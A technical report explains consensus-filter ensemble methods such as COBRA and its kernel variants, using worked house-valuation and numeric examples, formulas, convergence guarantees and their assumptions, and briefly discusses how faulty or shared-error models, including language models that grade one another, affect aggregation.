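# Consensus-filtered aggregation of AI ensembles and the single faulty model

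## What a consensus filter is and what it is asked to do

A consensus filter is a statistical rule for combining several predictors into one. Given a new case, the rule searches a store of past cases with known answers, keeps the ones that the predictors treat in nearly the same way as the new case, and returns the average of their known answers. It is an ensemble method, which pools several predictors in the hope that the pool makes fewer errors than its members do. In a survey of these methods, Polikar (2006) compared them to asking several doctors before an operation, and said they work only if the members make their mistakes on different cases.

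Take a buyer who wants to know what a house will sell for and has three valuation programs, A, B and C. The programs are the component models, and the house is the query. The buyer also has records of houses that sold last year, with the price each one fetched. These are the labelled cases, and none of the programs saw them in training. (That matters: a program that had memorised last year's prices would treat those houses differently from any new one.) The three valuations of a house, written in a row, are its prediction vector. In thousands:

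| House | A | B | C | Sale price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | 300 | 320 | 410 | unknown |
| House 1 | 305 | 315 | 404 | 318 |
| House 2 | 296 | 326 | 415 | 310 |
| House 3 | 298 | 313 | 418 | 314 |
| House 4 | 302 | 322 | 330 | 290 |
| House 5 | 350 | 375 | 408 | 362 |

The buyer first picks a threshold, ε. Two houses count as close for a program if its valuations of them differ by no more than ε. If ε is 10, houses 1, 2 and 3 are close to the query for all three programs, and their sale prices average 314. House 4 is close for A and B, but C valued it 80 below the query. Whether it stays depends on the agreement share α, the fraction of component models for which a case must be close. House 4 drops out at α = 1 (unanimity) but stays at α = 2/3, which changes the answer to 308. House 5 drops out either way. If no house had passed, there would have been nothing to average, and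 it would have been prudent to abstain, meaning to return no answer.

The three programs disagree badly about the query, with C's valuation 110 above A's. That gap doesn't affect the calculation, because the filter compares each program's output on the query only with the same program's outputs on past houses. The result, 314, is an average of sale prices, while the average of the three valuations is 343. Biau, Fischer and colleagues (2013) stressed this distinction in *COBRA*, the paper that brought the method to numerical prediction, because readers used to ordinary averaging tend to expect an average of the valuations.

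Two houses count as close if all three programs value them alike, so a city flat and a country cottage can be near neighbours. Has (2023) argues in *Gradient COBRA* that because each predictor works differently and may pick up different features of a case, two cases that all of them treat alike probably have similar true answers. Using the predictors to measure distance also avoids having to choose a good measure by hand, which is a hard part of many prediction problems.

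### Three things called agreement

People use the word "agreement" for three different events in this area, and a good deal of confusion follows from it.

In the house example, the component models agree that a past case resembles the query, but they can still give very different answers to the query itself.

A vote is based on agreement among the models' answers to a query. Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin (2001), in *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion*, described the simplest version: each classifier outputs a label, and the most common label wins, with ties broken at random. A vote needs no labelled cases, which saves the work of labelling but also means that the procedure never checks an answer against a known one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models that judge the same claims, and pointed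 out that two models can agree because both are right or because both are wrong in the same way. They use the term "false agreement" for cases where both models accept the same false claim.

Finally, in data cleaning, the models agree about the label of a training case. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, split a training set into parts, trained several learning algorithms on all parts but one, and had the resulting classifiers label the part left out. A classifier that disagreed with the recorded label flagged the case as suspect. One version of the procedure discards a case if more than half of the classifiers flag it, and another only if all of them do. In the house example, if a clerk typed 3,100 for 310 and all three programs put the house near 310, the procedure would discard the record.

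Brodley and Friedl also used the name "consensus filter" for the unanimous version of their procedure, but it has little else in common with the house-price procedure. Their filter takes a training set and returns a smaller one, which is then used to train a final classifier. The statistical consensus filter takes a query and returns a prediction, leaving the labelled cases unchanged. It also assumes that their labels are correct, which Brodley and Friedl's procedure does not.

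### Where the rule came from

Mojirsheibani (1999), in *Combining Classifiers via Discretization*, proposed the rule for classification, where the answer is a category. As Fischer and Mougeot (2018) describe it in *Aggregation using input-output trade-off*, a past case counted if each classifier gave it and the query the same label, and the prediction was the majority vote of the true labels of the cases that counted. Mojirsheibani published a smoother version in 2000, which gives a past case less weight the more classifiers treat it differently from the query, and in 2002 allowed a few classifiers, typically one, to disagree. Biau, Fischer, Guedj and Malley then extended the rule to regression, the prediction of numbers, in a paper that went online in 2013 and that later authors cite as 2016. Two numerical predictions are almost never identical, so they required predictions to be within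 ε of each other and replaced the majority vote with an average. COBRA stands for "COmBined Regression Alternative", and its papers call the component models "machines".

The classification rule closely resembles an earlier method. Huang and Suen (1993), in *The Behavior-Knowledge Space Method for Combination of Multiple Classifiers*, introduced a look-up table with one cell for every possible pattern of classifier outputs. Each past case goes into the cell for its pattern, and a query gets the most common true label in its cell. Kuncheva and colleagues gave an example with two classifiers, three classes and 100 past cases. Nine of those cases had the pattern "class 1 from one classifier, class 2 from the other", and six of the nine belonged to class 3. The table therefore returns class 3 for that pattern, which a vote could not do because neither classifier chose it. The table and Mojirsheibani's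 rule pick the same label whenever the cell has a single most common label, so the basic idea is probably at least six years older than the 1999 paper. The statistical papers added proofs about how good the combination becomes as the number of labelled cases grows.

Much of the later work responds to the rule's weakness that requiring unanimity lets any one component model rule out a past case. Statisticians were concerned about this problem well before anyone combined language models. Fischer and Mougeot called the unanimous version inadequate when one predictor is bad, and added the distance between inputs to the distance between predictions. Mojirsheibani and Pouliot (2021), in *A nearest-neighbor-based ensemble classifier and its large-sample optimality*, observed that a few poor classifiers can strip most past cases of any weight, including cases that belong to the query's own class.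 They dropped the exact match and used the past cases whose patterns differ from the query's in the fewest places.

### AI systems that check one another

Combining the outputs of several models is now routine. Gorbett and colleagues note that language models grade test answers, sift training text, supply the reward signal for training other models and monitor deployed systems, mainly because they are cheaper and faster than human annotators.

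Commercial products do this too. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, published in March 2026, announced two modes for Copilot's research agent. In Critique, one model plans the work and writes a draft, and a second model reviews and improves it. In Council, a model from Anthropic and a model from OpenAI each write a full report, and a third model summarises where the two agree and where they diverge. Microsoft reported that on a benchmark of 100 research tasks, Critique scored 7 points above the best system in the benchmark's original paper. The grader was a language model from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models Critique uses. According to the trade outlet CIOL, Perplexity's Model Council sends a query to three models at once, and a further model merges the answers and shows where they match, which helps the user judge how confident to be.

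In both councils, "agreement" means agreement on the answer. As described, neither looks up past queries with known answers, so neither is a consensus filter. Whether such systems would gain from one depends heavily on what happens when a member of the ensemble goes wrong.

Suppose program C misplaces a decimal point and values the query at 4,100. The mean of the three valuations jumps from 343 to 1,573, while the median stays at 320. A unanimous consensus filter has nothing to average, because C valued no past house near 4,100. At α = 2/3 the filter still returns 308. With three programs, then, the damage depends on the aggregation rule. With one model that drafts and one that reviews, there is no majority to outvote a faulty model. A reviewer that passes everything also leaves the same record as a good reviewer with nothing to correct.

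### Two questions about a faulty model

In this report, a component model is faulty if its outputs are badly wrong, either on all queries or only on some. We can ask whether the combined answer stays accurate despite the faulty model, and whether anyone can identify that model. These are separate questions, because a method can do well on one and fail on the other.

In the table of houses, C overshot the sale prices of houses 1, 2 and 3 by 86, 105 and 104, and the filter still returned a sensible 314. But the filter never compared C's valuations with the sale prices, so its output doesn't show that C is faulty. The buyer can find this out by making the comparison, since the records are available. Without the records, the buyer sees only that A and B are close together and C is far off. That could happen because C is wrong, or because A and B share an error and C is right. Language models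 share errors more often than chance would produce.

Identifying the faulty model doesn't guarantee a good answer either. If the buyer throws C out, any error that A and B share remains. *Calibrating an Imperfect Auxiliary Predictor for Unobserved No-Purchase Choice* (2026) makes the same point about its own two methods for pooling several predictors of how often customers leave without buying. Neither a weighted average nor a median corrects a bias that every predictor shares. The paper recommends a modest number of checks against the truth.

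How hard the two questions are depends on the kind of fault. Five kinds need telling apart, here with C as the faulty model:

- Constant output: C values every house at 250, whatever the house.
- Steady bias: C values every house 100 too high. Gorbett and colleagues met a real case of this in language models that leaned towards answering "yes". In just over half of the pairs they tested by text output, the two models' rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%.
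- Inverted output: C gets the order backwards, with high values for cheap houses and low values for dear ones. *Calibrating an Imperfect Auxiliary Predictor for Unobserved No-Purchase Choice* calls such a predictor "anti-monotone" and warns that it can confound naive pooling.
- Random output: C's valuations have nothing to do with the house. For a minority of erratic predictors the same paper prefers a median to an average.
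- A fault on rare queries: C is as good as A and B, except on thatched houses, which it values at ten times their price.

Checking any decent sample of labelled cases will reveal the first four faults, but it may miss a fault on rare queries. If one house in 2,000 has a thatched roof and the buyer holds records of 500 randomly chosen sales, the chance that the records contain no thatched house is about 78%. In that case C's record shows no sign of the fault, and C will pass both the filter and a direct comparison with sale prices until the first thatched house comes up for sale.

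## How the filter selects cases and makes a prediction

COBRA, the version of the filter for numerical answers, starts from a set of records with known answers and gets from there to a prediction in five steps:

1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Train the component models on the first part.
3. Run every model on the second part, which supplies the labelled cases, and store the prediction vectors.
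4. When a query comes in, run the models on it too. Keep each labelled case whose outputs lie within ε of the query's outputs for at least a share α of the models.
5. Average the true answers of the cases that remain.

The ensemble can mix models of any kind. The software that Biau and colleagues released combines five by default: two kinds of linear regression, a nearest-neighbour method, a decision tree and a random forest (an average over many trees). After step 3 the filter uses only outputs and labels, so comparing a case with a thousand input variables takes no more computation than comparing one with ten. Each query takes one comparison per model per labelled case.

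Because the data are split, the models can't learn from the records in the second part, and the filter can't average the records in the first. Biau and colleagues found that cutting the data in half is satisfactory when records are plentiful, but on one simulated problem with 1,200 records, the best cut gave about three quarters of them to the models. They also tried a thousand random cuts on that problem. The average squared error of a single cut was 0.312, and taking the median of the thousand predictions reduced it to 0.218. They advise computing the filter a few times with different cuts and using the mean or median. Someone whose models were already trained on other data, like the house buyer, can skip the split and use every record as a labelled case.

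### A worked example

Take three models and six labelled cases, with ε at 0.5. For the query, the models' outputs are 5.0, 5.2 and 5.1.

| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Label | Models that find it close to the query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 3 |
| B | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3 |
| C | 5.1 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 2 |
| D | 9.1 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| E | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
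| F | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0 |

Under unanimity, the filter keeps cases A and B and predicts 5.2, the average of 5.1 and 5.3. It excludes case C because model 3's output for it was 8.8, far from 5.1. At α = 2/3, the filter also includes case C, and the prediction drops to 5.1.

In symbols, let $r_m(x)$ be the output of model $m$ on the query $x$, let $X_i$ be the $i$-th labelled case and $Y_i$ its label, and let $c_i(x)$ be the number of models for which $|r_m(X_i) - r_m(x)| \le \varepsilon$. The last column of the table lists $c_i(x)$. The prediction is a weighted sum of labels:

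$$T(x) = \sum_i W_i(x)\,Y_i$$

Under unanimity, with $M$ models, the weights are

$$W_i(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{c_i(x) = M\}}{\sum_j \mathbf{1}\{c_j(x) = M\}}$$

and for a general agreement share they are

$$W_i(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{c_i(x) \ge \alpha M\}}{\sum_j \mathbf{1}\{c_j(x) \ge \alpha M\}}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator is therefore the number of cases that pass, and each of them gets the same weight ($1/2$ each for A and B).

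If no case passes, the formula divides zero by zero. Biau and colleagues set 0/0 equal to 0, which makes every weight and the prediction zero. This keeps the formula defined for every query, but the filter still makes a prediction instead of abstaining, so the house buyer would get a valuation of zero. A user who wants the filter to abstain has to add a check for a zero denominator before using the result. The convention does less harm when the labels have a mean of zero, because 0 is then the average label. Fischer and Mougeot rescaled their industrial data this way.

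### When the answer is a category

For classification, the filter tests for identical labels instead of closeness, as in Mojirsheibani's original rule. *A nonlinear aggregation type classifier* (Cholaquidis, Fraiman and colleagues, 2015) gives the rule for two classes, 0 and 1. The filter returns class 1 if more than half of the matching cases truly belong to class 1.

If no case matches, the 0/0 convention makes the sum 0, which isn't more than a half, so the rule returns class 0. It also returns class 0 for a tie. If class 1 means "tumour" and class 0 means "healthy", a patient whose pattern has never come up before is classified as healthy on no evidence. Ten two-class classifiers can produce 1,024 different patterns, so with a large panel, new patterns can come up fairly often unless the classifiers mostly agree.

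The meaning of α varies across these papers. Cholaquidis and colleagues use it for the share of classifiers that may disagree, so α = 0 means unanimity and α = 1/4 means an agreement share of 3/4. The *pycobra* paper (Guedj and Srinivasa Desikan, 2017), which describes a Python implementation, uses α for a proportion in the text but for a number of models in the pseudo-code.

### Choosing ε and α

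The threshold matters a great deal. Under unanimity, the query (5.0, 5.2, 5.1) gets these answers from the same six cases:

| ε | Cases kept | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | none | 0 |
| 0.2 | A | 5.10 |
| 0.5 | A, B | 5.20 |
| 2.5 | A, B, E | 5.83 |
| 3.5 | A, B, E, F | 4.88 |
| 5.0 | all six | 5.57 |

When ε is too small, the filter keeps very few cases or none, and any noise in one or two labels carries over into the prediction. When ε is too large, the filter keeps cases that have little to do with the query. If ε is large enough, it keeps every case and returns the mean of all the labels, regardless of the query.

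Biau and colleagues' software chooses ε and α together. It sets aside some records with known answers, runs the filter on them for each combination of ε and α, and keeps the combination with the lowest mean squared error. By default it tries 200 values of ε, from nearly zero up to a value proportional to the largest gap between any two predictions, and every possible value of α (1/M, 2/M and so on up to 1). With five models, that makes 1,000 combinations. The 0/0 convention can affect the choice, because if the labels are far from zero, each unanswered query adds a large squared error, which favours a larger ε or a smaller α.

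Biau and colleagues suggest reading a low value of the chosen α as a sign that some of the models may be much better than others, and a high value as a sign that they are about equally good. A low value can therefore alert the user to a weak model, but it doesn't identify which one.

Fischer and Mougeot compared tuning α with requiring unanimity, using eight models on 1,000 hourly records from an industrial air compressor. The mean squared error was 0.22 with unanimity and 0.15 with the tuned share. On data from six wind turbines, tuning cut the error by between 25% and 45%. But the best single model beat the tuned filter on all seven data sets (its error on the compressor data was 0.11), so tuning removed only part of the excess error.

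In simulations by Cholaquidis and colleagues, requiring all the classifiers to agree gave fewer errors than a looser requirement in one case and more in another. The first simulation combined ten nearest-neighbour classifiers, with 300 cases for training and 100 for the filter. Requiring unanimity gave an error of 2.9% on test cases, compared with 3.8% when nine of the ten had to agree and 4.6% when eight did. The second used five classifiers and only 30 labelled cases. There, requiring unanimity gave an error of 11.0%, compared with 6.8% when three of the five had to agree. The small number of labelled cases could explain the difference, as could the weakest classifier, whose error was 12.4% against 6.4% for the best. Neither unanimity nor a looser requirement looks safe as a default, and the paper recommends choosing α by cross-validation, which means hiding part of the data, predicting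 it from the rest, and repeating with a different part hidden.

### Smooth weights in place of a yes/no test

With a threshold, a small change in ε can decide whether a case counts. Case A counts in full at ε = 0.20 and not at all at ε = 0.19. Kernel versions of the filter avoid this abrupt change by using a kernel, a function that turns a distance into a weight, so a case loses influence gradually as its outputs move away from the query's.

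Guedj and Srinivasa Desikan (2019), in *Kernel-Based Ensemble Learning in Python*, proposed KernelCobra, whose basic form has the weights

$$W_i(x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lambda \sum_m |r_m(X_i) - r_m(x)|\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lambda \sum_m |r_m(X_j) - r_m(x)|\right)}$$

For the query in the example, the distances summed over the three models are 0.4 for case A, 0.7 for B, 4.1 for C and at least 6.0 for the rest. With λ = 1, A gets 57% of the weight, B 42% and C a little over 1%, and the prediction is 5.18. Raising λ has the opposite effect to raising ε. As λ approaches zero, the six cases become equally weighted and the prediction approaches 5.57, while a very large λ puts nearly all the weight on the nearest case, A.

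Smooth weighting has a drawback that gets little attention in the papers. An exponential weight is never exactly zero, so the filter always has something to average. For a query with the outputs (50, 50, 50), which resembles nothing in the table, the filter with λ = 1 returns about 9.0 because D is the least distant case. The yes/no version would have kept no cases, and a user who checked for that would have known to abstain. With a kernel, the user has to check the total weight before the division. For such a query, that total is tiny.

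There are two ways to apply a kernel to several models, and they treat partial agreement differently. KernelCobra's general form applies the kernel $K$ to each model separately and adds up the results:

$$W_i(x) \propto \sum_m K\big(r_m(X_i), r_m(x)\big)$$

In *Gradient COBRA*, Has applies it once, to the whole prediction vector $\mathbf{r}$:

$$W_i(x) \propto K\left(\frac{\mathbf{r}(X_i) - \mathbf{r}(x)}{h}\right)$$

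Here $h$ is the bandwidth, which has the same role as ε. With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernel of standard deviation 0.5, summing over models gives case C about 25% of the weight, since it is close under two of the three models. Applied to the whole vector, the same kernel gives C practically nothing. The sum thus behaves like a lenient agreement share, and the whole-vector form like a soft version of unanimity. Guedj and Srinivasa Desikan call KernelCobra a strict generalisation of COBRA, but that isn't quite right for the sum. With the yes/no test in place of $K$, C gets two thirds of A's weight, whereas unanimity gives it none. Has's form reproduces the unanimous filter if the kernel is a box.

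Either way someone has to choose the bandwidth. KernelCobra's software searches a grid of candidate values, as COBRA's does, and Guedj and Srinivasa Desikan report that the default values perform less well than tuned ones. Has changed the procedure in two respects. The earlier software in practice split the records three ways, with one part for training, one for the filter and one for tuning. Has uses cross-validation within the filter's part instead, so that no third part is necessary. And because the error usually traces a single valley as the bandwidth varies, Has finds the bottom by gradient descent:

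1. Rescale the models' outputs, for example to run from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the cross-validation error at a few random bandwidths and start from the best one.
3. Move the bandwidth a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat until the slope is nearly flat.

This needs a smooth kernel, a condition also listed on the software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. With a yes/no test, the error is flat between jumps, so its slope gives no direction to follow.

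In Has's tests on ten simulated problems, each with two kinds of input data, Gradient COBRA with a Gaussian kernel had a lower average error than the original COBRA in all 20 settings. It was also three to ten times faster on the problems that Has timed. Guedj and Srinivasa Desikan found KernelCobra the most accurate method on four of the six data sets in their own tests, but in Has's tests it did worse than the original COBRA on all five real data sets. On house sales in the Seattle area, its typical error was about 651,000 dollars, against 224,000 for COBRA and 210,000 for Gradient COBRA. Has doesn't explain the failure, but the bandwidth may have been far too narrow for prices in the hundreds of thousands. The weights would then round to zero in the computer, and the filter would have nothing left to average.

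The kernel form also works with very large panels. *Consensual Aggregation on Random Projected High-dimensional Features for Regression* (Has, 2022) uses random projection, which roughly preserves distances, to make long prediction vectors much shorter before applying the kernel. With high probability, the compressed filter performs nearly as well as the full one, so a user can include many redundant models without first selecting the good ones.

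### Weighting the outputs instead

When a query arrives, most ensemble methods combine the models' outputs for that query without consulting past answers. If they use labelled cases at all, they use them only to set the weights beforehand.

The simplest method is to average the models' predictions with equal weights, which requires no labels. Super Learner, the main method Biau and colleagues compared theirs with, requires labelled data. It holds out one block of the data at a time, trains the models on the remaining blocks and records their predictions for the held-out block. It then finds the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the weighted average of those predictions most accurate. It retrains the models on all the data and applies these weights to their predictions. The method of exponential weights is simpler than Super Learner. It measures each model's mean squared error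 $R_m$ on labelled cases and gives the model a weight proportional to $\exp(-\beta R_m)$, where a larger β penalizes errors more.

All three can use the six-case table, with its outputs standing in for Super Learner's hidden-block predictions:

| Method | Weight of model 1 | Weight of model 2 | Weight of model 3 | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.10 |
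| Super Learner | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 5.12 |
| Exponential weights, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 5.10 |
| Consensus filter, α = 1 | – | – | – | 5.20 |

Two of the methods give model 3 almost no weight because of its one bad miss, the 8.8 on case C. These methods therefore also produce a score for each model, which the filter does not. The predictions hardly differ because the models agree closely on this query.

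The filter and a weighted average give different predictions when the models share an error. Adding 1.0 to every output in the table and to the three outputs for the query leaves all the distances unchanged, so the filter still keeps A and B and predicts 5.2. The outputs for the query are now 6.0, 6.2 and 6.1, and no weighted average of them with weights like those above can be lower than 6.0. The filter's prediction doesn't change because the shared error also appears in the outputs for the labelled cases, which are paired with correct answers. If the error affected only the query, the filter would look for neighbours around the wrong point.

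Output weighting has its own advantages. It estimates only one number per model, whereas the filter needs labelled cases near every query. It can also predict values outside the range of past labels. If all three models predict 12 for a query, an average returns 12, but the filter can't predict anything above 9.0, the highest label it has.

Good weights can be hard to find. Brossier and Lafitte (2026), in *Analytical study of the optimal combination of binary classifiers*, sorted labelled cases by which classifiers had got them right, which gives at most 2^m groups for m classifiers. They showed that the best weights depend only on the sizes of these groups. In their example of 16 cases and three classifiers, an equal vote gets 12 cases right, while the first classifier alone gets 14, which no choice of weights can beat. For some data sets their measure of error has no minimum, and standard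 optimisation software can return different answers to the same problem. Although their groups resemble the cells of a classification filter, a new query can't be placed in one without knowing which classifiers are right about it. The consensus filter groups cases by the labels that the classifiers output, which are available for any query.

Guedj and Srinivasa Desikan also describe a hybrid for when labels are missing. It selects and weights past cases as KernelCobra does, but averages the models' outputs on those cases instead of the true answers. The hybrid therefore loses the filter's protection against shared errors. In the example with 1.0 added everywhere, its answer would also rise by 1.0.

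Biau and colleagues compared COBRA with Super Learner on eight simulated problems, each with correlated and with uncorrelated inputs. Each method had the lower average error in 8 of the 16 settings. Some margins were wide in both directions. COBRA's error was 9.4 against Super Learner's 25.1 in one setting, and 0.31 against 0.17 in another. COBRA was roughly five times faster. It also had a lower average error than exponential weights on three problems out of four. No method was consistently best in these comparisons. Anyone with labelled data can compare Super Learner with the kernel filter on their own problem using Has's library gradientcobra, which includes both.

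## What the statistical guarantees promise and assume

Given enough labelled cases, the consensus filter predicts at least as well on average as the best of its component models, even if nobody knows which model that is. Biau and colleagues proved this in the COBRA paper, in two propositions and a theorem. The result is useful because every standard method works well only under conditions that users can rarely check. Linear regression predicts well if the true relationship is linear but may do badly otherwise, and nearest-neighbour methods tend to get much worse as the number of input variables grows. With the filter, a user can include one method of each kind, and if one of them suits the data, the combination will predict about as well as that method once there are enough labelled cases.

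"At least as well" refers to the risk, an average squared error. Let $r^*(X)$ be the mean true answer for cases with the same inputs as the query $X$, and let $T_n(X)$ be the filter's answer. The risk is $E|T_n(X) - r^*(X)|^2$, where $E$ is the average over all possible queries and data samples. The risk measures distance to the mean answer, so it excludes the noise in individual answers, which no method can predict.

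### Splitting the error in two

The proof also uses $T(X) = E[Y \mid \mathbf{r}(X)]$, where $Y$ is the true answer and $\mathbf{r}(X)$ is the prediction vector. This is the average true answer over all queries that have the same prediction vector as $X$. No answer based only on the models' outputs could be better than $T$.

Suppose half of the houses that the buyer's programs value at (300, 320, 410) stand on a flood plain and are worth 250, while the other half are worth 350. None of the programs takes flooding into account, so all these houses share a prediction vector, and $T$ is 300. If the filter returns 310, its squared error breaks down like this:

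| | On the flood plain | Elsewhere | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter's squared error | 3,600 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| Distance from the filter's answer to $T$, squared | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance from $T$ to the house's worth, squared | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Cross term | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

More labelled cases would shrink the 100 but not the 2,500, because the outputs don't distinguish the two kinds of house. To reduce the 2,500, the buyer needs a program that accounts for floods.

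Proposition 2.1 rests on the same breakdown for any distribution of cases. Write the error $T_n - r^*$ as $(T_n - T) + (T - r^*)$ and square it:

$$E|T_n - r^*|^2 = E|T_n - T|^2 + E|T - r^*|^2 + 2E[(T_n - T)(T - r^*)]$$

The last term, the cross term, is zero because it averages to zero for any fixed data and prediction vector. With both fixed, $T_n$ and $T$ are constants, since they depend on the query only through its prediction vector. The value of $r^*$ still varies from query to query, but its average is $T$ by definition. So $T - r^*$ averages to zero, and so does its product with any constant.

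What remains is to compare $T$ with the component models. A conditional average has the smallest mean squared error of any function of the outputs, and "return model $m$'s output" is one such function. Hence

$$E|T_n - r^*|^2 \le \min_m E|r_m - r^*|^2 + E|T_n - T|^2$$

This argument works for any rule that uses the query only through its prediction vector, not only the consensus filter. $T$ is also at least as good as every function of the outputs, including every weighted average, so the result is stronger than the minimum over single models suggests.

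Proposition 2.2 concerns the filter itself. Let $\ell$ be the number of labelled cases and $M$ the number of component models. If ε shrinks towards zero while $\ell\varepsilon^M$ grows without limit, then $E|T_n - T|^2$ goes to zero. This holds for every distribution in which the true answers have a finite mean square, but the proposition gives no rate of convergence, and convergence could be extremely slow for some distributions.

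### What an extra model costs

Theorem 2.1 supplies a speed under stronger assumptions. If ε is proportional to $\ell^{-1/(M+2)}$, then

$$E|T_n - r^*|^2 \le \min_m E|r_m - r^*|^2 + C\,\ell^{-2/(M+2)}$$

for some constant $C$. The exponent comes from a trade-off in the choice of ε. Picture each prediction vector as a point in a space with one dimension per model. The filter averages the labels of the cases in a box around the query's point, and if the points fill the space, the box holds roughly $\ell\varepsilon^M$ of them. Three errors then matter:

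- Noise in the labels carries over into the average. This adds an error of order $1/(\ell\varepsilon^M)$.
- The box may be empty, in which case the filter returns 0 under the 0/0 convention. The chance of this is at most of order $1/(\ell\varepsilon^M)$ too, so the bound already includes the cost of blank answers.
- The cases in the box only resemble the query. If nearby prediction vectors have similar average answers, this adds an error of order $\varepsilon^2$.

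The best compromise between these errors sets $1/(\ell\varepsilon^M)$ equal to $\varepsilon^2$, which gives $\varepsilon = \ell^{-1/(M+2)}$ and an error of order $\ell^{-2/(M+2)}$.

Leaving constants aside, the numbers for 10,000 labelled cases are:

| Component models | ε | Extra term | Increase in labelled cases needed to halve the term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 6-fold |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 45-fold |
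| 20 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 2,048-fold |

With 20 models, the theorem's filter excludes hardly any labelled cases. If the outputs run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.66, every labelled case counts as close to a query whose outputs are in the middle of the range. Ignoring the constant $C$ also favours large ensembles, because $C$ depends on the number of models, $M$. The proof uses the number of small boxes needed to cover the range of possible outputs. Doubling that range without changing ε multiplies the number of boxes by $2^M$, about a million for 20 models.

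Biau and colleagues consider the filter's error term modest, since they combine about half a dozen models at most. They compare it with smoothing methods that work directly on $d$ input variables, whose usual error term is $\ell^{-2/(d+2)}$. With 10,000 cases and 100 inputs, this term is 0.84, while the filter's term with five models is 0.07, however many inputs there are. In effect, the filter is such a smoothing method with the models' outputs as its inputs. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that no method can beat this kind of rate in the worst case if one can assume only smoothness. So using the prediction vectors more cleverly wouldn't remove the problem, unless the vectors have some further structure.

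But a method that only has to match the best component model can do so with far less excess error, meaning error beyond that of the benchmark it tries to match. *Optimal rates for aggregation of affine estimators* (Peng, 2026) gives the lowest achievable worst-case excess error for methods that weight outputs. With $M$ models and $n$ cases, it is on the order of $\log(M)/n$ for matching the best single model and $M/n$ for matching the best weighted average, the latter as long as $M$ is no larger than $\sqrt{n}$. For 20 models and 10,000 cases, these come to 0.0003 and 0.002, against 0.43 for the filter. The filter's figure is higher because it estimates $T$, which can have any smooth shape, rather than just one weight per model. The extra error seems worth accepting mainly when no weighted average of the outputs would be good, for example because all the models share a bias.

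### The assumptions, one by one

Theorem 2.1 needs all of the following:

- The labelled cases are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the query.
- The component models come from other data. Nobody used the labelled cases to train them.
- The number of models, $M$, stays fixed as the number of labelled cases grows.
- The true answers and the models' outputs all lie within some fixed bound.
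- $T$ is smooth, in the sense that there is a constant $L$ such that prediction vectors a distance $\delta$ apart have average true answers at most $L\delta$ apart.
- The agreement share α is 1, or tends to 1.
- The threshold ε shrinks at the stated rate.

Proposition 2.2 doesn't require smoothness, and it replaces a fixed bound with a mild condition on very large outputs, which any bounded model meets.

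The smoothness condition is easy to overlook because it concerns the models as well as the world. Suppose a model values all cottages at 300 and all flats at 301, but cottages actually sell for 250 and flats for 400. The average price then jumps by 150 when the valuation moves by 1. A filter with ε at 10 would mix cottages and flats. The theorem still applies with $L$ at 150 or more, but $C$ grows with $L$, so the bound is useful only when the sample is very large.

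The theorem requires the share α to tend to 1. With five models, α can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so from some point on it must equal 1, which means requiring all five models. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that always requires four out of five, and Biau and colleagues left fixed shares below 1 to future work. Their software also chooses ε and α by trial on the data, whereas the theorem sets them in advance, so strictly speaking the proof doesn't apply to the filter people run.

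According to Fischer and Mougeot, Mojirsheibani's 2000 paper on classification lets the number of classifiers, $M$, grow with the sample instead of keeping it fixed. His 2002 version, which tolerates a few disagreements, stays consistent (its error tends to the lowest possible error) if the number of classifiers left after removing the dissenters still goes to infinity. That reasoning doesn't apply to a panel of three or five models.

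The theorem requires the models to be trained on separate data, so its "best component model" is the best of those trained on the first part of the records. Without the filter, the user could have trained the same model on all the records and perhaps done better, but the theorem doesn't cover that comparison. For output weighting, the split isn't always necessary. Peng studied affine estimators, whose predictions are a linear function of the training answers plus a constant, and showed that training and weighting them on the same data doesn't change the best achievable rate for weighted averages.

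The labelled cases have to match the queries, but the models' training data can come from anywhere. One paper relied on this in a physics problem, predicting a coefficient that describes how waves scatter electrons in the Earth's radiation belts. The component models had learned from data at only four values of one input, and some of the test cases had values in between. The paper used part of the test data as labelled cases for the filter. The filtered ensemble beat every component model in three of the four comparisons and came close to the best of them in the other. Matching the labelled cases to the queries can be hard when an AI system's users keep changing what they ask.

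### Models that resemble one another

The guarantees require the labelled cases to be independent of one another, but the component models don't have to be independent and can be arbitrarily similar.

If an ensemble consists of 20 copies of one program, a past case is close to the query for all of them or for none, so the filter gives the same answer as it would with one copy. With 10,000 cases, the theorem's extra term is 0.43 for 20 models and 0.002 for one. The larger figure is far too pessimistic here because it comes from counting all the boxes needed to cover a 20-dimensional space, while the copies' prediction vectors lie along a single line. Only boxes that can contain a prediction vector matter to the proof, so the same argument gives 0.002 for the 20 copies.

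Real models aren't exact copies, but models that predict the same thing reasonably well must have outputs that rise and fall together, so their prediction vectors stay near a line or some other low-dimensional set. Kpotufe showed that the error of nearest-neighbour averaging depends on the dimension of the data near the query, even when that dimension is unknown. Kpotufe and Garg extended this to kernel methods in 2013, as *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) and *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) both recount. The filter averages over neighbours in much the same way, so its error with correlated models is probably much lower than $M$ alone would suggest.

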